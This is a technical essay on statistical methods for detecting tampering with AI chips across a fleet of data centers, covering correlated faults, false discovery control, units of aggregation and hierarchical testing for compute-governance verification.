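Kanduri, Mamica and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations*, shuffled the labels on real biological datasets so that every null hypothesis was true, then applied BH. At a 5% level, BH flagged nothing in more than 95% of the datasets, as it should. In a few of the others, it flagged up to 20% of everything tested. In data on metabolites, small molecules whose levels tend to move together, it sometimes flagged about 85% of the metabolites.

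Kanduri and colleagues warn that a long list of findings can be entirely false. For the illustrative fleet, a list of 800 flags is strong evidence of tampering only if errors on different chips are independent. When Kanduri and colleagues compared correction methods, Benjamini–Yekutieli produced large batches of false findings less often than BH, and the batches were smaller, but it also found fewer real effects. Few researchers use it. Among recent DNA methylation studies that named one of the three methods Kanduri and colleagues searched for, 31% used BH and fewer than 2% used Benjamini–Yekutieli.

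*Variance of the number of false discoveries* (Owen, 2005) showed that the variance formula for independent tests is inadequate when tests depend on each other, and gave one that accounts for their correlations. Shang and Guo credit Owen, Efron (2007), and Schwartzman and Lin (2011) with finding that dependence mainly affects how much the false share varies.

In the rack example, the fleet would average 10,000 false flags a day whether chips err independently or share rack faults. The standard deviation would be about 100 if they err independently and about 430 with the shared faults. The daily count varies only moderately because each of the 139,000 racks has its own faults, which mostly average out. Only faults that reach across sites can produce a round like the worst one in the table.

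### When a fault and a campaign look the same

A regulator who has allowed for correlation can tell whether a cluster of flags is too large to be chance. If 30,000 chips at one site fail enclosure checks on the same night, the cluster is clearly too large, but the cause could be a cooling fault or the operator.

By Bayes' rule, the odds of tampering after seeing the cluster equal the odds before seeing it, multiplied by how much more likely the cluster is under tampering than under a fault. Suppose each of the 100 sites has a site-wide cooling fault once a year, and a site-wide tampering campaign happens somewhere in the fleet once in ten years. Faults then outnumber campaigns by 1,000 to 1. If both would produce the same readings, the multiplier is 1, and the odds stay at 1,000 to 1 against tampering no matter how many more readings the same sensors provide.

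A stricter threshold doesn't help, because it removes the flags from both tampering and shared faults or from neither. Correct p-values can't separate the two causes either. If shared faults give an honest chip a tampering-like score on one day in 2,000, BH at 10% would flag nothing until 50,000 chips had such scores, for the same reason that it doesn't flag chips that fail an inaccurate pass-or-fail test. A tester who leaves shared faults out of the null distribution will get many flags, but nearly all of them will come from cooling faults.

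To tell the two causes apart, the regulator needs a different kind of information, which can come from other chips, records of what happened that day, or readings that the suspected fault should not affect. An operator trying to hide tampering can interfere with each of these, some more easily than others.

### Comparing chips that share the same faults

If attestation starts to fail at one operator's sites after a firmware release, the regulator can check other operators who installed the same build. Similar failure rates across operators suggest that the build is the cause. A much higher rate at one operator suggests a local cause, which could be tampering or a fault. The same comparison works for chips that share a production batch or a supplier of power equipment.

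Comparing a chip with a group removes whatever the chip shares with that group, including tampering. If a share *s* of the comparison group has been tampered with, a tampered chip's average score relative to the group is 5(1 − *s*) in the illustrative model. Suppose the 1,000 tampered chips fill fourteen neighboring racks. A tampered chip then scores about 0 against the rest of its own rack, so the test misses it, but 4.95 against its whole site, where 1% of chips have been tampered with.

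The tester therefore has to choose which errors to accept. Comparing chips within a rack cancels the effect of a broken coolant pump but hides any tampering that covers the whole rack. Comparing them with the whole site reveals the tampering in the fourteen racks but also flags every rack whose pump has failed. Neither comparison detects a site-wide campaign, which a regulator can see only by comparing the site with others that may have different cooling and weather.

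Some chips have no suitable comparison group. Five companies own most of the world's AI computing power, and one of them may be the only user of a particular chip or firmware build. Comparing chips also makes it difficult to catch tampering before delivery. If someone at a factory or distributor modified an entire batch, its chips would all match and look normal when compared with each other.

Manufacturers could make firmware comparisons much stronger by choosing at random which racks get each update first. If failures appeared only in the racks that had just received it, the update would be the likely cause, because the operator did not choose those racks. An operator who knew the list could tamper with exactly those racks, so the manufacturer would have to keep it secret until the update arrived. Nobody appears to have tried randomizing the rollout order as a defense against tampering.

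### Allowing for recorded events

Many shared faults are logged, so a tester can judge readings taken during a power cut or maintenance window by a more lenient standard, or leave them out. If 90% of the rack-wide faults in the earlier example matched a log entry, the regulator would have about 14 unexplained racks a day to investigate instead of about 140.

But the operator usually writes the log. Cui and colleagues attribute Delta's eight system-wide outages to one tornado, two file-system errors, three network problems and two rounds of maintenance. An outsider could check the tornado against weather records, and perhaps some network problems against a carrier's records, but would have to rely on the operator for the file-system errors and maintenance, which make up half of the total. Delta's staff announced the outages in public status updates, and a regulator could require something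 similar, since an operator cannot easily backdate a public notice.

An operator who is tampering has a strong incentive to log a false shared fault. Suppose honest operators log 90% of their shared faults and a dishonest one always invents a log entry to cover its tampering. A matching entry then multiplies the odds of tampering by 1/0.9, or about 1.11, making tampering slightly more likely. A log entry therefore counts in an operator's favor only if it would be hard to fake.

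Truthful entries can also mislead. Someone may have to power down the rack to open an enclosure, and the operator may accurately record this as maintenance. The tampering caused the recorded event, so a tester who excuses everything that happens around maintenance also excuses the tampering. It would be safer to excuse only the missed reading and require the chip to pass a test as soon as the power is back. This would catch modified firmware that stays on the chip, but not someone who copied a secret key and left everything else as it was, unless the enclosure kept a permanent trace of being opened.

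### Letting the fleet define what is normal

A tester with millions of readings can use the fleet itself to estimate how honest chips behave. In *Large-Scale Simultaneous Hypothesis Testing*, Efron proposed this approach for genomics, where the scores of thousands of genes often spread more widely than theory predicts. If most genes have no effect, nearly all the scores in the middle of the histogram come from true null hypotheses. The analyst fits a bell curve, which Efron calls the empirical null, to those scores and uses its center and width in place of the theoretical 0 and 1 to judge how unusual each score is.

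An empirical null works very well against a disturbance that affects every chip. In the worst round of the earlier table, the honest chips' scores centered on 0.95 instead of 0, and BH flagged 255,000 of them. If the tester had subtracted the 0.95 and adjusted for the width of the distribution, BH would have flagged about 840 tampered chips and 93 honest ones.

The fitted curve, like any bell curve fitted to ordinary readings, is less reliable in its tail than in its middle. If the estimated width is 5% too small, a cut-off meant to flag 84 honest chips flags about 210. The fit also doesn't account for a gross fault that affects only a few chips, because their readings fall outside the middle of the histogram. If 1 chip in 1,000 has a dead network card, those chips sit far out in the tail beside the tampered ones, and both groups look equally abnormal against the fitted curve.

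When faults are confined to one site, that site needs its own curve, which makes the method vulnerable to large tampering campaigns. If an operator tampers with 1% of the site's chips, the middle of the histogram hardly moves and the tampered chips still stand out. If the operator tampers with every chip, the curve centers on 5 and no chip looks unusual. If the operator tampers with 80%, the curve would probably center on the tampered chips. The untampered 20% would then be the outliers, but their scores would be so low that a test for high scores would not flag them.

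The empirical null relies on tampering being rare within the group used to fit it. That is reasonable for the whole fleet, with 1 tampered chip in 10,000, but unsafe for a site whose owner controls every chip. The tester could fit the curve separately for each site and check whether its center is far from those of other sites. A large difference would show that something had happened to the whole site, but the regulator could not tell from this alone whether it was a cooling fault or a tampering campaign.

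### Readings that a shared fault should not affect

The remaining option is to find a reading that responds to tampering but not to the fault. Heat shifts an enclosure's electrical readings but does not change a valid signed statement of which firmware a chip is running. A cooling fault would explain why a site's enclosure readings all drift on a hot night while its chips still attest correctly, but it would not explain why the chips also start to report unapproved firmware.

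Such a reading can outweigh very long odds. At the site where cooling faults outnumbered campaigns by 1,000 to 1, suppose only one cooling fault in 10,000 coincides with widespread reports of unapproved firmware, while half of all campaigns produce them. When both signals appear, the odds of a campaign rise by a factor of 5,000, making it five times as likely as a fault. If the firmware is in order, the odds against a campaign only double, to about 2,000 to 1, because half of campaigns leave the firmware alone.

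Those invented numbers hold only if the fault does not affect the reading. Heat does not change firmware fingerprints, but a bad update can, as the corrupted measurements on HP's computers showed. A firmware release on the same day would therefore weaken the evidence. The regulator needs to choose a reading that the suspected fault would not affect. When a network is congested, for example, a fast reply to a delay-based location check still shows that the chip is nearby.

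A tester can also use readings that a cooling fault affects and tampering does not, such as coolant temperature. A real fault should warm the coolant before the enclosure readings drift, and should affect the racks on the same loop. But an operator who owns the thermometers can report any temperature, and one willing to lose a few hours of computing can switch off the pumps before opening the enclosures. Switching off the pumps would cause a real cooling fault, so even accurate coolant readings would not rule out tampering.

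## Should evidence be judged by chip, rack, site or operator?

Faults cluster within racks, sites and operators, and a regulator can also judge each of these groups as a whole. The level at which it pools and judges evidence is the unit of aggregation, and the regulator can answer a different question at each level. In the table, each of ten hypothetical operators runs ten sites and has a million of the illustrative fleet's chips.

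| Unit | Null hypothesis | Tests per round | Score limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip | Nobody has tampered with this chip | 10 million | 5.73 |
| Rack | Nobody has tampered with any chip in this rack | 139,000 | 4.96 |
| Site | Fewer than *r* chips at this site are tampered chips | 100 | 3.29 |
| Operator | This operator does not tamper with its chips | 10 | 2.58 |

Each limit keeps the chance of any false verdict at its level to 5% per round. Bigger units have a lower limit because there are fewer of them to test. But a bigger unit contains more untampered chips, and their noise can hide the tampered ones.

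### Adding up the scores

The simplest way to pool a group of *m* chips is Stouffer's method, which adds up their scores and divides by √*m*. If the chips are untampered and their scores are independent, the pooled score has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, like the score of a single chip. If *k* of the chips are tampered, the pooled score rises by 5*k*/√*m* on average.

How well this works depends on where the 1,000 tampered chips are. They might be scattered among the racks of one site, spread across all 100 sites with ten at each, or concentrated in fourteen full racks at one site. The table gives the average pooled score of an affected unit for independent chips and for chips whose scores have a within-site correlation ρ of 0.01, which increases the variance of a total.

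| Pooled over | Limit | One site, scattered | Ten at each site | Fourteen whole racks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rack, independent | 4.96 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 42 |
| Site, independent | 3.29 | 15.8 | 0.16 | 15.8 |
| Operator, independent | 2.58 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| Rack, ρ = 0.01 | 4.96 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 32 |
| Site, ρ = 0.01 | 3.29 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| Operator, ρ = 0.01 | 2.58 | 0.16 | 0.016 | 0.16 |

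A site total reveals 1,000 tampered chips at one site if the chips' readings are independent, but misses them completely if the correlation between readings, ρ, is 0.01. It misses ten tampered chips per site in either case. A rack total misses a single tampered chip but reveals a rack full of them, even when readings are correlated. A sum therefore suits dense tampering, which affects a large share of the group.

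If each tampered chip scores 5 on average, the tester may not need to pool, since BH at 10% finds about 757 of the 1,000 tampered chips in any of these patterns when errors are independent. But if the attacker finds a gentler method that raises the score by only 1, BH would find practically none of them, while the total for a fully tampered rack would average 8.5 and exceed the limit almost every time.

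This advantage depends on how strongly the chips are correlated. With a limit corrected for the correlation, the rack total would catch a gently tampered rack 94% of the time at ρ = 0.01 but only 2% of the time at ρ = 0.1. Chips in the same rack are probably more strongly correlated than chips in different racks, because they share more equipment.

### The highest score

A tester can also judge a group by its single most extreme chip. To keep the chance of a false verdict on any of the 100 sites to 5%, the highest score at a site has to exceed 5.73. This is the same limit as for single chips, because the 100 sites still contain 10 million chips. Grouping by itself therefore gains nothing in this case, but the test does give a verdict on each site. If each site has ten tampered chips, there is a 93% chance that at least one of the ten at a given site exceeds 5.73 and the test catches the site.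 A test on the site's total score would almost never catch it.

The maximum also copes much better with shared faults. Its Bonferroni limit is valid under any correlation, so nobody has to estimate ρ.

*Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2010) compares a test based on the largest reading with one based on the sum of squared readings. To be detected among *m* readings, a single abnormal reading must be about *m*^(1/4) for the sum test but only about √(2 ln *m*) for the maximum test. For a site of 100,000 chips, these thresholds are roughly 18 and 4.8.

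The highest score often misses the problem when many chips are only slightly off. If 1,000 chips at one site each score 2 higher than they should, the site's highest score exceeds 5.73 in only about 9% of rounds. Their pooled score averages 63, so a test on the sum would nearly always catch them if the chips were independent.

### Higher criticism

Some tampering falls between those cases, too sparse for a sum to detect and too weak for the maximum. Higher criticism is a method for this middle ground that grew out of a story told by the statistician John Tukey. In the story, a young researcher reports that 11 of 250 tests are significant at the 5% level, and a senior colleague replies that chance alone would produce 12.5 on average.

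Tukey proposed measuring how far the number of significant results exceeds the number expected by chance, in standard deviations. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, extended this to every significance level at once. If *F*(*t*) is the share of *N* chips with p-values at or below *t*, the higher criticism statistic is the largest value, over a range of *t*, of

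√*N* × (*F*(*t*) − *t*) / √(*t*(1 − *t*)).

An honest site of 100,000 independent chips would have about 48 chips scoring above 3.3, with a standard deviation of about 7. The site where 1,000 chips score 2 too high has about 96 more, an excess of 14 standard deviations. Higher criticism detects that excess without the tester having to know beforehand that 3.3 is a good threshold, but it doesn't identify the chips responsible.

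When tampering raises a chip's readings by a small amount, the most informative score is, in theory, about twice that shift. In a simulation with a million readings, Donoho and Jin raised 1,000 of them by about 2.04. Counting readings above 2 would give an excess of about 3.3 standard deviations, and counting those above 4 would give about 4.4. Few tampered chips score above 4, but an even smaller share of honest chips do.

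These results suggest that the best test depends roughly on how many chips in a group of *m* have been tampered with. Above about √*m*, a sum works well. Below about *m*^(1/4), the maximum does as well as any other test. In between, higher criticism can detect weaker tampering than either. For a site of 100,000 chips, the two boundaries are about 316 and 18 tampered chips. Donoho and Jin also proved that BH, when used only to test whether any chips have been tampered with, misses the same weak tampering in the middle range as the maximum does.

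But this theory describes what happens as *m* grows without limit, and 10 million chips are too few for it to be accurate. For 1,000 tampered chips in the illustrative fleet, higher criticism can in theory detect a shift of about 1.5, and the maximum can detect a shift of about 2.0. By direct calculation, the excess reaches five standard deviations only when the shift is about 2.6. Donoho and Jin warn that the samples needed near the theoretical boundary can become enormous.

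The choice of limit matters too. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2014) reports simulations in which honest groups of 125,000 exceeded a score of about 31 once in 1,000 trials. That limit is high mostly because the smallest p-value can produce a huge score by luck. Ignoring p-values below 1/*N* lowered it to about 5.

Correlation is a more serious problem. If ρ is 0.01 and the search covers p-values up to one half, as Donoho and Jin often recommend, an honest site would exceed a limit of 5 in more than 40% of rounds. Restricting the search to very small p-values helps because a slight shift across the whole site changes the number of extreme scores less, relative to its usual variation, than the number of moderate ones.

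Assuming the wrong distribution can distort p-values even when measurements are uncorrelated. In their review, Donoho and Jin apply higher criticism to 3,571 gene measurements from leukemia patients. Simulation from a bell curve gave a p-value of about 5 in 100,000, but reshuffling the real data gave about 1 in 100. The reshuffling removed correlations between genes, so those correlations can't explain the gap.

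A tester who doesn't know how widespread the tampering is can use both a maximum and a sum. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) explains that the two are often nearly independent in large samples, so their p-values are easy to combine. Splitting the error allowance evenly between them raises the site limit on the sum only from 3.29 to 3.48. The sum still needs a correct estimate of ρ.

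The Cauchy combination test, which Liu and Xie introduced in 2020, avoids some of this difficulty. It converts each p-value *p* into tan(π(½ − *p*)), which is very large when *p* is very small, and averages the results. A few extreme chips dominate the average, so in practice the test behaves more like a maximum than a sum. *Asymptotic Theory for Combining Dependent p-Values for Global Hypothesis Testing* (2026) reports that Liu and Xie proved the test's tail approximation for correlated scores when the number of p-values is fixed and each pair of scores follows a two-dimensional normal distribution. A regulator would apply the test to 100,000 chips at very strict significance levels, which is a harder case.

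### At least *r* chips

All of these tests check whether anything is wrong anywhere in a group. At a site with 100,000 chips, something may often be wrong for reasons that don't matter much. Benjamini and Heller (2008) proposed a more useful test, called a partial conjunction test, of whether at least *r* of the *m* chips are affected. Its null hypothesis is that fewer than *r* are.

A test for at least 3 tampered chips in a rack of 72 drops the two smallest p-values and applies an ordinary group test to the other 70. With the Bonferroni method, this means multiplying the third-smallest p-value by 70. The test is still valid because a rack with at most two tampered chips has at least 70 honest ones, and the 70 largest p-values in the rack, taken in order, are at least as large as those of any 70 honest chips.

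Which group test to use depends on how the p-values within a group are correlated. Bogomolov (2021), in *Testing partial conjunction hypotheses under dependency, with applications to meta-analysis*, notes that Stouffer's and Fisher's methods need independent p-values. Simes's method, which compares each p-value with a sliding limit as BH does, is also valid under some forms of positive dependence, and Bonferroni is valid under any dependence. Bogomolov proved that BH still controls the FDR on a list of groups under most kinds of dependence she considered, provided the group test is suitable. A regulator could therefore apply BH to racks without the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which reduces power, even if the racks' combined p-values lack the positive dependence that BH normally relies on.

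*Discussion of "Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research"* (2012) explains that running the test for *r* = 1, 2, 3 and so on until it first fails gives a lower bound on the number of affected chips. For a site with 1,000 tampered chips scoring 5 on average, Simes's method would typically show with 95% confidence that at least 780 chips are affected, which is much more informative than showing only that something is wrong at the site.

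The 95% applies only if the regulator picked the site before seeing the readings. If it picked the worst-looking of the 100 sites, a simple correction for that choice reduces the bound to about 450. The same caution applies to a block of racks that an analyst circles on a floor plan after seeing the readings.

Partial conjunction tests can also be far too cautious. If no chip in a rack has been tampered with and the tester looks for at least three that have, at a level of 1 in 1,000, the chance of a false verdict is only about 2 in 10 billion, because the test allows for two tampered chips. In *A procedure for multiple testing of partial conjunction hypotheses*, Dickhaus, Heller and colleagues call the standard approach potentially "extremely conservative" when there are many groups. They suggest discarding groups with large p-values before testing the rest.

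A shared fault still counts toward *r*, and the test can't distinguish it from tampering. But a well-chosen *r* does allow for routine, isolated faults. An *r* of 1,000, for example, is well above the 100 or so false alarms a day that a site produces at a per-chip rate of 1 in 1,000.

### How many chips matter?

The choice of *r* is a policy decision that depends on what the rule is meant to prevent. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on rules for large-scale AI work, defined as thousands of chips running for several months. Under a rule like that, three tampered chips at one site would matter little, and *r* could be in the hundreds or thousands.

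*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) works out how many chips inspectors would have to examine to enforce a ban on certain training runs. Under the proposal, each chip's firmware occasionally saves a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory. Inspectors then take a random sample of chips, check their serial numbers, read their logs and look for physical tampering. The owner has to produce a training record that matches each fingerprint. Inspectors need to find only one chip from a forbidden run to expose the whole run.

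Suppose *n* of the *C* chips took part in the run and a share *w* of those saved a fingerprint. A random inspection finds a chip with a saved fingerprint with probability *wn*/*C*, so *s* inspections all miss with probability (1 − *wn*/*C*)^*s*. A 90% chance of finding at least one takes about 2.3 × *C*/(*wn*) inspections. Shavit's example has 10 million chips worldwide, the same number as the illustrative fleet, and a run of about 10²⁵ operations, which would keep about 1,300 of the assumed chips busy for 30 days. Catching that run within 30 days would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

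Larger training runs take far fewer inspections to catch. In a fleet of 10 million H100s, catching a run the size of GPT-3 would take 2.4 million inspections a year, equal to about a quarter of the fleet. Catching one 400 times as large would take about 6,000 a year.

In both a partial conjunction test and Shavit's scheme, the regulator decides how large a violation has to be before it matters. The partial conjunction test puts that number into the null hypothesis, because sensor readings are noisy and only a large group of them is convincing. In Shavit's scheme a physical inspection is conclusive, so one tampered chip proves the violation, and the number determines how many chips to inspect. Location doesn't affect random sampling, so about 23,000 random inspections would find at least one of the 1,000 tampered chips with 90% probability whether those chips were at one site, spread evenly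 or in whole racks.

Shavit shows that an attacker who uses fewer chips for longer lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%, since a longer run gives inspectors more rounds of sampling. Splitting the run among several owners evades detection more effectively. If 100 operators each contribute 1% of the chips, inspectors who audit only one of them need about 100 times as many inspections there. Shavit proposes treating all owners as one, which makes the fleet the unit, and accepts that this is practical only for the largest runs.

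For some rules, *r* has to be 1. A single smuggled chip breaks an export rule, and one breach can endanger many chips. Petrie and Aarne discuss enclosures that lock a chip's firmware when opened, and point out that attackers would need to obtain a working copy of the firmware only once to unlock all their devices.

### A million chips and one honest operator

"No chip tampered with" is a poor null hypothesis for an operator with a million chips, because it is almost certainly false. At the illustrative base rate of 1 in 10,000, the operator would have about 100 tampered chips. Even at a rate of 1 in a million, it would have a 63% chance of having at least one, compared with 0.1% for an operator with 1,000 chips, so the test would mostly measure fleet size.

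Rejecting the hypothesis also does not identify who tampered with the chip. A thief, a bribed technician or a distributor could have done so before or after the operator received it. A regulator needs to know whether the operator tampers with chips as a practice or tolerates tampering, and the rate and pattern of tampering are more relevant to that than whether any occurred.

A better null hypothesis is that the share of an operator's chips that are tampered is no higher than a tolerated rate. Suppose the tolerated rate is 1 in 10,000 and inspectors examine 20,000 of the operator's chips at random. At that rate, they would find two tampered chips on average, and eight or more only about once in 900 such audits. If the operator had tampered with 1,000 of its million chips, they would find about 20 on average and almost certainly at least eight.

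The tolerated rate also allows that operator 100 tampered chips. This does little harm under a rule about runs that use thousands of chips, but would be indefensible under an export ban.

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, three of which concern people rather than chips: whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. These naturally provide evidence about an operator. They are available sooner than new hardware, but Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people are in on the violation and how loyal they are.

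### Who is the operator?

The term "operator" is ambiguous because several companies may own, rent or use the same chips. The AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic don't own most of the chips they use, and Epoch AI notes that Microsoft rents chips from neoclouds and then rents them to its own customers. A company may also co-own a data center with the site's developer or with outside investors, as Meta will at its planned Hyperion site.

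A single flagged chip might have an owner, a landlord, a reseller and a tenant, any of whom might deny responsibility. The cloud company is usually the best one to hold responsible for physical tampering, but a tenant running its own software might cause an odd reading without the company knowing.

Sites have the same problem when several companies rent space in one building. The building is a sensible unit for explaining faults, but a verdict against it would punish tenants who had nothing to do with the violation.

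Someone can also divert a chip before it is installed at any site. Epoch AI says that Nvidia and other vendors often deliver to server assemblers first, and that installation can take weeks or months after delivery. Site and rack tests can't detect a diversion before installation, but a test that tracks each chip by serial number can.

### Where the enclosure ends

The way chips are enclosed can determine the smallest unit by which evidence can be judged. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes designs with one chip per enclosure and others in which several chips share an enclosure and a single "guarantee processor", which signs statements on their behalf. In the shared design, readings from the enclosure cannot single out one chip as suspicious.

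According to Petrie and Aarne, the boundary could go around a chip, a circuit board, a tray, a rack or a whole data center. Larger enclosures are probably quicker to design and deploy, because they don't have to fit closely around a particular chip and can follow standard rack dimensions. They also require fewer tests. In the illustrative fleet, with Bonferroni limits, a break-in that makes an enclosure sensor score 5 would be detected 52% of the time with one sensor per rack and 23% with one per chip.

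However, one successful break-in to a rack enclosure exposes every chip inside, and its larger surface has more room for flaws. Repairs are also harder, since ideally nobody would open the enclosure after it is sealed. The failure rates in Lablup's cluster and Meta's Llama 3 run imply roughly 12 to 16 failures a year in a rack of 72 chips. Even if only one in ten required opening the enclosure, technicians would open the average rack more than once a year, and each opening would look like tampering or make real tampering easier to hide.

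Petrie and Aarne suggest sealing in spare chips so the rack can keep working after a few fail. This is easier in Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, where the chips connect through central switches, than in Google's TPU systems, where they form a grid and one failed chip disrupts the routing.

The industry is already moving toward treating the rack as a unit for other reasons. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, which VentureBeat calls the first rack-scale platform for confidential computing, encrypts all links among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Confidential computing hides data even from the machine's owner and lets an outsider check what code is running, a process called attestation. A regulator could use the rack's cryptographic boundary as the unit for attestation. Each chip could also have its own boundary within the rack, since an enclosure built into the chip package protects the chip from early in the supply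 chain and forces an attacker to use advanced tools.

Some proposals treat the whole facility as the unit. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* requires guards, access control and inspection, and doesn't rely on seals or signing keys alone. The talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* suggests extending attestation across a data center and adding tamper-evident cameras that third parties could access. These systems can work with existing chips, but a breach of the building casts doubt on every chip in it.

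The facility is also the unit an inspector visits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists checks that inspectors could make there, such as counting chips by their identifiers, looking for modifications, and comparing the power a data center draws with what its declared chips should need. The power comparison makes sense only for a building or a large part of one. Shavit instead suggests taking servers to a neutral inspection site, where an inspector can judge a chip without entering the data center.

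### Units that hide things

Small violations can go undetected in large units, and an operator may be able to choose how large the units are. If somebody tampered with 210 chips at one site, the site's pooled score would be about 3.3 with independent errors, just over the limit. If the operator persuaded the regulator to count its ten buildings as one campus, the same tampering would produce a score of about 1.05.

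An operator can evade a partial conjunction test by splitting its chips among more units. If a site comes under suspicion at 1,000 tampered chips, an operator with ten sites could tamper with 999 at each, or nearly 10,000 in total. To stop operators from choosing units that hide tampering, the regulator should fix the units before each round, using facts that are hard to change, such as rack serial numbers, street addresses and electricity connections. It should also set a limit for the operator as a whole, which means testing several levels at once.

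Rack boundaries are harder to redraw, but an operator could keep rack totals low by spreading tampered trays across many racks, one in each. This would not change the maximum chip-level statistic, nor would it affect chip-level BH if errors were independent.

### Which unit for which purpose

Evidence should be judged by chip for export rules, and whenever one stolen key or diverted chip does real harm, with BH controlling the share of false flags. No other unit follows a chip from the factory to its final owner. The main objection is that one bad firmware build can flag thousands of chips, making one event look like thousands of pieces of evidence. That is a good reason to group the flags by possible cause before anyone acts on them, but it doesn't make the rack or site responsible for a missing chip.

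Evidence of break-ins should be judged by enclosure, whatever its size, because that is what the sensor measures. Smaller enclosures are better because each break-in or false alarm affects fewer chips. But someone who needs protection within a year or two could reasonably choose an existing rack-sized enclosure over waiting for a chip-sized one.

Rack totals are the natural test for slight tampering with whole racks, which chip-level tests miss. Until somebody has measured the correlation between untampered chips in a rack, a suspicious rack total should only prompt a closer look. If the correlation is 0.1, the rack total would have almost no power to detect a shift of 1, and improving the sensors would be a better use of effort.

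A partial conjunction test, which checks whether at least *r* chips at a site are in violation, is better for deciding which sites have a serious problem than a site total or a test for at least one violating chip, provided *r* is based on the rule. Publishing *r* tells attackers how many chips they can misuse without failing the site test, but keeping it secret would make the verdicts hard for an honest operator to contest. It is therefore safer to publish *r* and rely on chip-level flags and random inspections for smaller violations.

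Rules about very large training runs call for random inspections drawn from the whole fleet. These inspections still work when sensors are correlated, chips are cleverly arranged or owners collude, but they cover only chips the inspectors know about. Baker and colleagues treat hidden data centers and scattered collections of undeclared chips as a separate problem, and no sampling plan solves it. Better algorithms would also shrink the run needed for a given capability, and Shavit acknowledges that they, like faster chips, would increase the number of inspections.

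Penalties should fall on the operator, and only for confirmed tampering above the tolerated rate, supported where possible by evidence of what its staff did. The argument for strict liability is that any tolerance invites abuse, and that an operator penalized for every tampered chip, whoever did it, has the strongest incentive to guard its racks. This is persuasive for small fines, which work like a deposit on each chip, but much less so for revoking licenses, since almost all operators with a million chips would eventually lose theirs.

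## How can several levels and repeated rounds be tested together?

BH limits the share of flagged chips that are honest. Inspectors visit sites, though, and BH doesn't limit the share of honest sites among those with flagged chips. In one round of the illustrative fleet, BH at 10% flags about 757 tampered chips and 84 honest ones. Suppose all the tampered chips are at one site and the false flags fall at random across the fleet. Each honest site has a 0.99⁸⁴, or 43%, chance of having no false flags, so about 56 of the 99 honest sites have at least one. The inspector's list then has about 57 sites, 98% of them honest. If inspectors visit racks instead and the tampered chips fill fourteen of them, the list has about 98 racks, 86% of them honest.

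This happens because true flags cluster while false ones scatter. All 757 true flags are at one site, but the 84 false flags are spread across 56 sites. *The p-filter* (Barber and Ramdas, 2015) reports the same pattern in a simulation of 1,000 tests in 100 groups of ten, with real effects in only ten of the groups. BH kept the share of false flags among individual tests within its target but flagged many groups that contained no real effect.

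Running BH separately at each site doesn't control the false share at the sites an inspector would visit. If nobody has tampered with anything, BH at 10% flags something at about 10 of the 100 sites in every round. The false share averages 10% over all 100 sites, as it should, but it is 100% at the flagged sites, which are the ones the inspector would visit. *Adjusting for selection bias in testing multiple families of hypotheses* (Benjamini and Bogomolov, 2011) gives an example with 100 groups of two tests and no real effects. An analyst picks the groups whose smaller p-value is below 0.05, then tests each group at a 5% error rate. On average, about 51% of the chosen groups produce a false finding.

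### Testing from the top down

Benjamini and Bogomolov's solution is to make the tests inside the chosen groups stricter when fewer groups are chosen. Applied to sites and chips, it works like this:

1. Give each site one p-value. Simes's method sorts the site's *k* chip p-values, multiplies the *j*-th smallest by *k*/*j*, and takes the smallest result.
2. Run BH on the site p-values at level *q*.
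3. If BH selects *R* of the *m* sites, run BH on the chips inside each selected site at level *q* × *R*/*m*.

The factor *R*/*m* is there because the procedure limits an average over the selected sites. When *R* sites are selected, each has a weight of 1/*R* in that average. Any of the *m* sites might be selected, and each contributes at most (*qR*/*m*) × (1/*R*) = *q*/*m*, so the total is at most *q*.

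*Testing hypotheses on a tree* (Bogomolov, Peterson and colleagues, 2017) extends this to any number of levels with a method called TreeBH. At each level, TreeBH multiplies *q* by the share of groups selected at every level above. Suppose the 1,000 tampered chips fill fourteen of the 1,389 racks at one site. If TreeBH selects that site and those racks, it tests their chips at 10% × 1/100 × 14/1,389, or about 0.001%. Even at this strict level, the BH limit rises quickly inside each rack because nearly every chip there scores high. The final cut-off is about 7.5 in a million, compared with 8.4 in a million for BH on the whole fleet. TreeBH finds about 749 tampered chips instead of 757 and avoids nearly all the false flags.

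Testing sites before chips could also save a regulator work, because, as Bogomolov and colleagues note, a tester needs to collect data on a group's members only after selecting the group. If checking a chip meant taking it out of its rack, a regulator with an easier test for whole sites could check chips only at the sites that test selected. Each site's p-value would have to come from the site test, since Simes's method needs the chip readings first.

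### Testing all levels at once

Barber and Ramdas's p-filter uses all the p-values together and flags a chip only if both the chip and its site look suspicious. It starts with a chip limit and a site limit, both equal to *q*, and then repeats three steps:

1. Keep the chips whose own p-value is within the chip limit and whose site's p-value is within the site limit.
2. Lower the chip limit until the total number of chips times the limit, divided by the number of chips kept, is at most *q*.
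3. Lower the site limit in the same way, using the total number of sites and the number of sites that still have a chip on the list.

It stops when neither limit changes. The chips still on the list are the flags.

In an invented example, three sites have four chips each and *q* = 10%. Somebody has tampered with all four chips at site A, the first chip at site B and none at site C.

| Site | Chip p-values | Site p-value | BH flags | Top-down flags | p-filter flags |
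| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.045 | 0.004 | all four | all four | first three |
| B | 0.010, 0.30, 0.55, 0.90 | 0.04 | first | first | first |
| C | 0.040, 0.25, 0.50, 0.80 | 0.16 | first | none | none |

BH on all twelve chips uses limits that rise in steps of 0.0083. The sixth-smallest p-value, 0.045, is within its limit of 0.05, so BH flags six chips, which means sending an inspector to all three sites.

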